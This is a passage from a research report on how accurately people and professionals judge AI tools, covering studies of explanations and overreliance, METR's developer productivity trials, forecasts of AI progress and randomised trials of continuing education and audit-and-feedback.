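She correctly applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, but she started with the wrong percentages. Suppose the tool's errors are unrelated to how hard people find the questions, as ChatGPT's were in the mathematics test. She should then have expected a strong tool to get, say, 90% of all questions right and a weak one 60%. Her estimate would have started at 75% and dropped to 66% after any failure, easy or hard. She needed better starting assumptions, which a course could supply, rather than more careful thought about the failure.

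### Explanations

Users also judge a system by how it explains its answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and rated the chance that each answer was correct. In one part, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and found that longer ones raised participants' confidence but not their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind was a nine-word statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]". The participants' AUC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

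The models had useful information that their ordinary explanations did not convey. The probability that a model assigned internally to its own answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, against about 0.6 for people who read the explanations. People were less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". In cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination were both better, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

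Relying on the model to flag its doubts also has limits. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every LLM tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. Most predicted their successes better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

The clearest measurements of how explanations help and harm come from medicine. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, ten of which the AI classified correctly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of assistance. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people had the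 AI's help.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus a heat map of the image areas that mattered | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus a written explanation by an LLM | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. The LLM's explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects per image stayed the same, people given these explanations would do worse than people with no AI once the AI's accuracy fell below about 61%.

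*Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim et al. found explanations increased people's reliance on LLM answers, while links to sources helped them reject wrong ones. Readers can check an answer against a source, but an explanation from the same system mostly adds claims they have to take on trust.

### Doctors and the order of advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong AI suggestions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, even when they came with a fluent LLM explanation. On the same task, 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article on the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, calls expertise a firewall. The lead author thinks an expert can test an explanation against what she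 already knows, while other people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

That seems plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to, because the doctors working alone named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. They had few correct judgements that a wrong suggestion could overturn, so their accuracy could not fall far. The comparison with students is more informative because both groups did the same task.

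The study also varied when people saw the advice. Some made a diagnosis alone and then reconsidered it with the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a point for the public and two points for the doctors, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The researchers also measured deference, classifying participants as deferential if they got every case wrong in which the AI was wrong. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors. The largest rise among doctors was 19 percentage points, for those who saw LLM explanations. But the study divided 153 doctors among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so that rise amounts to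 three or four people. Each doctor also saw only two or three wrong suggestions, which makes it hard to classify anyone reliably.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort and gives clinicians their own answer to compare with the AI's. The evidence that it makes professionals defer less to AI is suggestive at best, and in this study it did not make final diagnoses more accurate.

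### Learning from use

"Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect? Measuring the Human Generalization Function" suggests that people might get better at judging LLMs simply by using them more. Recent experiments indicate that this depends on whether users find out which answers were wrong.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with the same basic design. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard enough that a separate group had scored 47%. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates talked with an LLM adviser. The researchers told the LLM to argue for the right answer in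 all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much the participants had learned to trust it.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an LLM that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the LLM that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, so four conversations with an LLM that was always wrong had not taught people to distrust it. Participants tended to rely heavily on the LLM from the start and to pull back only when they saw evidence of errors. In a later experiment, they followed LLMs 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

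A professional gets less feedback than the first group did and has a harder lesson to learn. A single correction is enough to expose an adviser that is always wrong. But if a tool errs 5% of the time, a lawyer who checks five of its answers has a 77% chance of finding no errors. She may then conclude that the tool doesn't need checking, and so stop collecting the evidence that would correct her.

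When people do get feedback, they adjust too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, in 30 rounds each. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at a different level for each task. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. At that rate, the lawyer in the worked example would have stopped at about 45% instead of 35%. This might usefully limit her overreaction, but it would also slow her down when the evidence was good.

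Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had similarly found, before most people had much experience with LLMs, that participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In the same way, a lawyer who sees a tool summarize contracts well could come to trust it with court procedure.

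Biswas and colleagues also found that participants who scored higher on AI literacy started with higher expectations of the AI's accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people too trusting, but regulators should not assume that AI literacy makes people more cautious.

People may keep following a false rule about what an AI can do even after plenty of feedback. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices, each time giving a mathematics problem to either a human or an AI and then learning whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the problems that humans found easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 55% of participants settled on that policy and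 34% gave everything to the AI. When it was presented as a "black box" with no human traits, 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI. This small change in presentation helped considerably, but about a quarter of people still had not settled on the best policy after 60 rounds of immediate and accurate feedback.

### Which errors a course could correct

False general rules are the best targets for a course. In a few minutes, a teacher can use examples from the tool that the class uses to refute the rule "If it can do the hard part, it can do the easy part." She can do the same for the beliefs that a long explanation is a sign of accuracy and that skill at one task carries over to another. The black-box result suggests that such rules are fairly easy to correct, since participants did better without being taught. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that training could reduce projection,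 though they did not test it.

A course also has to replace the old rule with measured error rates for the tool and the kinds of work its students do, and someone has to update the figures when the tool changes. "Ignore human difficulty" was the right lesson for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics but may be wrong for another model or task. Without current figures, a lawyer may learn that her old assumptions are unreliable but not what to expect instead.

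Someone who doesn't know a subject may see no difference between a right answer and a fluent wrong one, and a course cannot teach them to see it. A teacher can give them an error rate and advise them to look outside the answer, by opening the cited source or checking a sample against the original documents. They then learn to verify answers instead of guessing which ones are good.

Professionals often know the subject, which is the main reason to expect them to do better than the lay people in most of these experiments. But that knowledge comes from years of training and practice in law or medicine, and a short course on AI can't supply it. It also covers only part of the work they use LLMs for. A tax lawyer can spot a wrong answer about tax more easily than one about immigration law, where she may have little to judge by except how fluent the text is.

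## Professionals' own estimates compared with measured results

Professionals who use AI at work know their subject and see the system handle real tasks, so their estimates of its abilities should be more accurate than those of volunteers in a 12-minute online survey. To check this, a researcher first has to know what the professionals are estimating. A lawyer who says that AI is "very good at research" may mean that the tool answers most questions correctly, that she gets more done with it, or that it will soon be able to do much of her job. A researcher can test the first claim by marking the tool's answers and the second by comparing the lawyer's work with and without it, but can't test the third until the predicted date arrives. The lawyer may be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, and a survey question such as "How useful is AI in your work?" doesn't separate them.

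### A trial with experienced developers

The best-known test of how well professionals judge their own gains from AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and METR gave basic live training in Cursor.

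Developers in METR's study forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR also described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who forecast time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. They also seem to have known that the AI's code was unreliable, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most reported making major changes to the code. But they misjudged how much time AI saved them. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Some said the work took less effort, which could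 make it feel faster, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear. Another possible reason is that each developer did a given job only once, as in ordinary work, so nobody could compare how long it took with and without AI.

More practice did not obviously help, as the researchers found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown would leave a gap of 22 percentage points between the developers' estimate and the measured effect. The result is much weaker evidence about other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the results of repeat trials could range from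 a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, involving 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut the time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero effect.

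METR thinks both estimates are probably too low because some developers and jobs were missing from the study. A growing number of developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI, which are the kind on which AI saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each job had taken. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

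If the 18% estimate is about right, the returning developers' old belief that AI saved them 20% became nearly correct within a year, but not because they had learned anything. A teacher who told experienced developers in July 2025 that AI would slow them down would have been citing the best evidence available, but the lesson was probably wrong by the end of that year.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that didn't require anyone to give up AI. Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures the gain from a better model, not the gain from using AI at all, so it can't replace the 2025 figure. But it shows how much one change of model can matter to a professional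 who formed her opinion on the previous one.

### What professionals report about their gains

Most surveys collect professionals' estimates without measuring their results, so the estimates can only be compared with measurements of different people. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both self-estimates and a field measurement of the same thing from the same people.

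Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) ran one of the more careful surveys, asking 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about two quantities that people often confuse. These were speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more their work was worth with it. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in an hour an elaborate dashboard that would otherwise take days, even though her project hardly needs one.

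Answering identically worded questions, the median worker estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI during a period that included March 2025, though they were different people doing different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could find public work by only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be far from typical.

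METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, this weakly suggests that knowing a measured result can change what people believe about themselves. But the staff may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of the company's staff, partly because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

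Reported gains can also fall while the tools improve. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The reason is unclear from these figures alone. The earlier answers may have been too optimistic, developers may now spend the saved hours correcting output, or the second survey may have reached different people.

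A developer may also be right about her own speed but wrong about her team's gain, because colleagues spend part of the time she saves checking her code. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that AI coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry through to the software the firms produced. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, as reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

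People underestimate how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants from the general public said they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On easy versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Surveys that ask professionals how much they rely on AI may therefore produce estimates that are too low.

### Rating one's own work with AI

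Developers can time themselves, but judging whether an answer is right is harder. The most detailed comparison of people's estimates with their measured accuracy comes from members of the public. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants worked on them with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards, they estimated three scores out of 20.

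| Score out of 20 | Participants' average estimate | Measured average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own, using ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT on its own | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Their own, without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 (3,543 people in an earlier study) |

Participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four questions and their own score with it by three and a half. The estimate for ChatGPT alone is rough. Its spread is wider than a 20-point scale allows, so a few people must have entered impossible numbers, but the groups whose answers had a normal spread gave averages close to 18. Participants correctly thought ChatGPT would have scored better without them.

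Before they started, participants expected to score 16.0 with AI, and their estimates were slightly less accurate after they had done the problems. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.62, close to the 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found for people judging an LLM's answers. In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid for accurate self-assessment, added a group that worked without AI, and found the same pattern. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people through three rounds of problem-solving, reports that the gap between believed and actual performance widened as they used AI more, especially on complex problems. Some other factor could have increased both the gap and AI use.

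Fernandes and colleagues also reported that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This suggests that training could make self-assessment worse, but their data support a much narrower claim. They measured literacy with a 31-item questionnaire on which people rated their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Only technical understanding correlated significantly with overestimation, and the correlation was weak (0.21). The correlations for critical appraisal (0.10) and practical application (0.05) were not statistically significant.

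A correlation of 0.21 means that self-reported technical understanding of AI accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The average person overrates their score by 3.5 questions, and someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overrate theirs by roughly 0.8 of a question more. Most of the error is therefore unrelated to what people say they know about AI.

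The weak correlation may only reflect how generously people rate themselves, whatever the subject. A person who rates herself generously on a questionnaire will probably rate her test score generously too, and that alone would link the two. Technical understanding had almost no correlation with the number of problems people solved (−0.06), which fits this reading. Both the weak correlation and the link that Biswas and colleagues found between AI literacy and optimism are also only correlations, so they can't show that a course would make anyone overconfident.

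### Experts who expected too little

Most of the errors so far have been overestimates, but experts forecasting what AI systems will be able to do have mostly underestimated them. In 2022 a forecasting tournament collected predictions from experts in the field and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their probabilities with what had happened by mid-2025.

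| Result that AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

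An unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, and these four results all depend on the same general progress, so they aren't four independent tests. Still, every miss was in the same direction. The forecasters with the best general records did worse than the people who knew the field.

A more recent forecast may also prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters how long a task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, within the range of the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

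Specialists also misjudge AI in their own professions. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters in 2025, most experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but AI had already reached it early in 2025.

The machine learning experts who forecast a 38% time saving in METR's first trial were too optimistic, and the experts in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic. The tournament experts were forecasting test scores several years ahead, while METR's were forecasting the time saved by using an existing tool on a mature project with strict standards. Even now, high test scores do not guarantee good work in such a setting. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for its employees,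 not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

Expectations also depend on where people work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed American adults and Anthropic's staff. Among the adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of the staff. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of their present job. The staff may know more about what is coming, or may be too impressed by their own product, and the forecasts can't be checked yet. The researchers asked about present gains and future abilities separately, which is useful because a professional asked only whether AI will "transform" her work might say yes because of either one.

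### Why self-rated literacy is a weak test of a course

Organisations often judge an AI course by asking people to rate their own understanding before and after it. The scores are easy to collect, but they can rank courses in the wrong order.

Suppose a legal research tool is right 80% of the time. One lawyer expects it to be right 95% of the time and rates her own understanding of AI 6 out of 7. In her training course, she grades a set of the tool's answers and is surprised by how many errors she missed. She now expects 82% and rates herself 4. Another lawyer starts out expecting 90% and rating himself 4. His course teaches him to write better prompts, and afterward he expects 95% and rates himself 6. Self-ratings would make his course look more successful, even though his error grew from 10 points to 15 while hers shrank from 15 to 2.

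The questionnaire Fernandes and colleagues used would probably not have detected this, because none of its three scales predicted how many problems people solved or how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Doctors are also often poor judges of what they need to learn.

Self-ratings can also fail to show that a course worked. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students attended a workshop on AI literacy and then did a science task with an LLM. The workshop had clear effects on how they used the LLM, but their ratings of their own AI skills hardly changed, and no single dimension changed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The ratings also did not predict how well students regulated their use of the LLM or performed on the task.

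## Randomised trials of continuing education

The best way to find out whether a course changes what people do at work is to randomly assign some people to attend and compare them with the rest. Otherwise the course can look more effective than it is, because people who sign up for training may already be more careful than their colleagues. Most trials of this kind are in medicine, where researchers can often check patients' records to see what a doctor did.

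Louise Forsetlund and colleagues pooled randomised trials of continuing education for Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. Their review, *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (2021), covers 215 trials of courses, seminars and workshops, with more than 28,000 health professionals, most of them doctors. The search for trials ended in November 2016, so none involved an LLM.

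### What a typical course changes

Some trials recorded a yes or no, such as whether a doctor ordered a recommended test. Others recorded an amount, which the reviewers converted into a percentage change relative to people who took no course. The table shows results for courses compared with no course.

| What the trials measured | Comparisons | Average gain | Median gain | Middle half of the gains |
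| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following the desired practice, yes or no (percentage points) | 65 | 6.79 | 4.00 | 0.29 to 13.00 |
| Following the desired practice, as an amount (% change) | 28 | 44.36 | 20.00 | 6.00 to 65.00 |
| Patients' health, yes or no (percentage points) | 15 | 3.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 4.00 |
| Patients' health, as an amount (% change) | 28 | 8.35 | 2.00 | −1.00 to 21.00 |

The averages are higher than the medians because some courses did very well. If five trials had gains of 0, 1, 4, 10 and 19 points, for example, the median would be 4, but the two best trials would pull the average up to 6.8. Someone who picks a course without knowing anything about it should therefore expect a gain closer to 4 points than to 7.

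If 50 out of 100 practitioners already follow the recommended practice, a course with the median effect raises that to 54, so the organisers train 25 people for each one who changes. Some trials counted patients instead of practitioners, in which case four more patients in every hundred get the recommended care. The gain was 0.29 percentage points or less in a quarter of the comparisons (at most one person in 345) and 13 points or more in another quarter (at least one in eight).

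A course can still be worth paying for if it gets only four in a hundred lawyers to start checking an AI tool's output. If the tool has a 5% error rate, a check costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, a lawyer who skips the check loses a net $200 on average each time. If a one-hour course takes up $200 of each lawyer's time, training 100 lawyers costs $20,000. The four who start checking save a total of $800 each time they all use the tool, so the course pays for itself after 25 uses each, provided they keep checking. A regulator may be less satisfied than an employer, because clients of the lawyers who still don't check are no better protected.

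The median gain for patients was 0.10 percentage points, or one patient in a thousand, which is less than the practice figures might suggest. The patient results come from a smaller set of comparisons, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how much of a change in practice reaches patients. Ali, Sethi and colleagues (2025) are more positive in *Impact of continuing professional development (CPD) on patient outcomes*. They screened 1,562 records, found 17 studies that assessed patients' health, and report that 14 had positive results, such as fewer episodes of low blood sugar or shorter stays in intensive care. But a count of positive studies doesn't show how large the benefits were, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find a benefit. Ali and colleagues also note that follow-up was short.

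Forsetlund and colleagues rate the evidence for gains in both practice and patient outcomes as moderate certainty. Reinar, Forsetlund and Rose (2021) explain in *Etterutdanning kan bedre helsearbeidernes praksis og pasientenes helse*, a Norwegian summary of the review, that they marked the evidence down because it was unclear how well most trials had guarded against bias. They did not mark it down for the wide variation between trials, which they had expected. The rating therefore applies to the average effect, which is small, and a bar association approving a new course can't tell from it whether that course will produce no gain or a gain of 13 points.

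The typical gain has shrunk as trials have accumulated. *Improving knowledge and changing behavior towards guideline based decisions in diabetes care* reports that the 2009 version of the review had 81 trials and a typical gain of 6 points (interquartile range 1.8 to 15.9). The same paper tested a team-based course for doctors and found changes of a similar size. Forsetlund and colleagues think more trials comparing courses with no course are unlikely to alter the result, and they have stopped updating that comparison.

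### What went with larger effects

The reviewers also tested whether 22 features, listed in advance, could distinguish trials with large effects from those with small ones. The results are only associations across trials, because each trial randomised who took a course but the organisers chose what kind of course to run. A feature linked to larger effects may therefore only stand in for something else. Testing 22 features at the usual 5% level would also produce about one false positive even if none of them mattered.

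Courses seem to change behaviour more where few people already follow the recommended practice. This could be simple arithmetic, since a course that persuades 8% of the people who don't yet follow the practice adds 4 percentage points where half already follow it and 0.8 points where 90% do. Training a whole profession to distrust AI output would then spend most of its hours on people who already check it, and a short test beforehand could identify the others.

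Simple behaviours also changed more than complex ones. A course will therefore probably be better at getting a lawyer to open every case she cites before filing than at teaching her to tell which AI answers are likely to be wrong, and so when she can safely skip that check.

In the trials, it was also easier to get people to do more of something than to do less of it. A lawyer who distrusts an AI tool can add a check or stop asking the tool about court procedure, and the trials suggest that adding a check will be easier to teach. That would make under-reliance harder to correct, because a doctor would have to stop redoing work that a good system has already done properly.

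Trials with shorter follow-up found larger effects, as one would expect if new habits fade. A test given a week after an AI course will probably overstate what participants retain a year later. Under New Jersey's rule, a lawyer who takes one technology class at the start of a cycle and the next at the end of the following cycle could go almost four years between classes.

In a further exploratory analysis, courses did better if they gave participants feedback, set them goals or let them compare themselves with others. Of these features, feedback has the best independent support for AI, since participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed it to learn to distrust a bad adviser. A course could provide feedback by marking lawyers' guesses about a tool's outputs.

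Some of the other associations are a poor basis for advice. Shorter meetings were associated with larger effects, and skills training and follow-up prompts with smaller ones. Practising a skill is unlikely to make training less effective. More likely, organisers used short sessions for easy messages, and added practice and reminders when they expected resistance.

Trials at high risk of bias also had larger effects. So did trials that analysed the wrong unit, for example by randomising doctors but analysing their patients as if each had been randomised separately. The effect of a typical course may therefore be a little smaller than the pooled figures.

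### Lectures, workshops and hours

The trials can't settle whether workshops work better than lectures. Only three, with 370 professionals, compared interactive meetings with lectures on a yes-or-no measure of practice. Another, with 192, measured practice as an amount, and one with 54 measured patient outcomes. Forsetlund and colleagues rate this evidence as very uncertain. Across all the trials in their review, lecture-style teaching was associated with larger effects, whereas the 2009 version had favoured a mixture of lecture and discussion. Because this association changed as trials were added, it is a poor basis for designing courses.

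Mandates usually set training in hours, but the evidence on duration is even thinner. For all other comparisons of format and length, the review has two trials on professional practice, with 19 and 20 professionals, and one on patient outcomes, with 113 participants. The trials therefore give regulators no basis for choosing between one, three and six hours of training.

Ali and colleagues are more definite about design. In the studies they reviewed, programmes that combined several components, taught practical skills and continued support afterwards did better than stand-alone sessions. That is plausible, although a hospital willing to provide months of support may already have been trying harder to improve.

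Courses may change behaviour more than alternatives such as text messages, fees or office systems. In six trials with 1,402 professionals, courses alone beat the alternatives by an average of 9.99 points, but Forsetlund and colleagues have low certainty in that result.

### Showing people their own results

The obvious alternative to a course is audit and feedback, in which someone measures a professional's work against a standard and shows her the result. The latest version of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, by Noah Ivers and colleagues, reviews 292 trials, with evidence up to June 2020. Most of the trials tried to change what doctors prescribed or which tests they ordered. The median gain in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 0.0 and 8.6. The average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The two can differ partly because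 the average, unlike the median, gives larger trials more weight.

Courses and feedback both produce small gains on average, and the gains vary a great deal. The medians, 4.0 for courses and 2.7 for feedback, do not show that courses work better, because they come from different trials of different practices and 56% of the groups in the feedback review also received some education.

*Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports that the median effect of feedback was 7 points in the 2003 version of the review, and *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* reports that it was 4.3 points in the 2012 version. In the 2012 version, a quarter of the interventions had no effect or a negative one. One possible reason for the decline is that ordinary practice has improved, since feedback, like courses, achieves more where people start from a low level.

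Ivers and colleagues found that feedback had larger effects when it described the individual rather than the team, compared her with top performers, came from a respected colleague, or included a plan for improvement. Unexpectedly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. These findings are again mostly associations across trials, though direct comparisons support showing people how their peers perform.

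A law firm could apply this to AI by sampling each lawyer's AI-assisted documents every few months, counting the errors she missed, and showing her the count beside that of the firm's most careful lawyers. Unlike a certificate, this would record what she does. But it would cost more than in medicine, because another lawyer would have to find the errors by hand, while a computer can often pull a doctor's prescriptions from the records. A small sample could also mislead her, as can a short test in which a tool makes no errors.

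Another approach is to find out why people don't follow a practice and choose a remedy to fit. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, a Cochrane review published in February 2026, covers 79 trials of this. Tailored strategies did slightly better than untailored ones, with an odds ratio of 1.49, which would raise the number of people following a practice from 50 in 100 to about 60. Compared with no strategy, the odds ratio was only 1.34, which would raise it to about 57. Unless untailored strategies do harm, tailoring is unlikely to beat them by more than it beats no strategy, so the two sets of trials must differ in other ways and neither figure is precise.

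For AI, tailoring would mean teaching the lawyers who overrate their tools and finding time for those who knowingly skip checks.

### Choosing one's own courses

Many professionals must complete a set number of training hours but choose their own courses, which works only if they can recognise gaps in their knowledge. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' ratings of themselves with an outside measure, such as an exam or an observed procedure. Of the 20 comparisons, 13 showed little relationship, none, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive one. Several studies found that self-assessment was least accurate among the least skilled doctors and among the most confident.

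Two of the studies show how this affects the choice of courses. In one, 17 British family doctors with extra training in children's palliative care listed what they needed to learn. They identified biomedical gaps well but missed eight of the 11 most important needs, which concerned matters such as ethics and communication. In the other, 93 American clinicians rated their confidence at injecting a knee joint and then injected a model knee. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do (a correlation of −0.25). After a course, their confidence matched their skill somewhat better, but they were still overconfident.

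The studies in the review were small and mixed, many used volunteers, and Davis and colleagues call their quality suboptimal. More of them involved trainees than practising doctors. The seven positive results show that doctors can sometimes judge themselves well, for example on recognising smallpox.

Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, take a milder view of the wider evidence, concluding that self-assessment is moderately accurate, with systematic errors. They also point out that many studies confuse calibration with discrimination (which they call resolution), and that a doctor's answer of "somewhat confident" cannot be scored because it doesn't correspond to any percentage.

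In one review, people who predicted right after studying how much they would remember made predictions that correlated at 0.42 with their later performance. When they waited before predicting, the correlation was 0.75. A feedback form at the end of an AI class therefore collects people's judgments of their learning too early.

People also tend to study what interests them, even when they know they need something else. Warnings only partly work. In several experiments, people who were told that material can feel easy without having been learned still let the feeling sway them. Those experiments concerned people's own learning, not AI output, but they are a reason to doubt that telling lawyers to ignore fluent writing will be enough.

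A lawyer who overrates her research tool has little reason to choose a class on its failures. She may choose one on electronic evidence instead, while a colleague who already distrusts the tool takes the AI class. This is a reason to make the AI class compulsory, if compulsion works, or to test people first and use the results to decide who should take it. Showing people what good work looks like may also help. *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, a systematic review, suggests that doctors may judge themselves better after watching a benchmark performance on video, especially if they have little experience of the skill. The equivalent for AI might be a set of outputs that an expert has already marked.

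### Agreed practices and changing tools

The reviewers could measure "compliance with desired practice" only because every trial started with an agreed idea of what doctors should do, and in most cases the right practice would be much the same a year later. A rule that a lawyer must open every case she cites fits this pattern well. It is simple, it asks her to do more of something, and an auditor can check whether she did it. For a course that teaches such a rule, four in a hundred is a reasonable first guess at the effect, though the profession is different.

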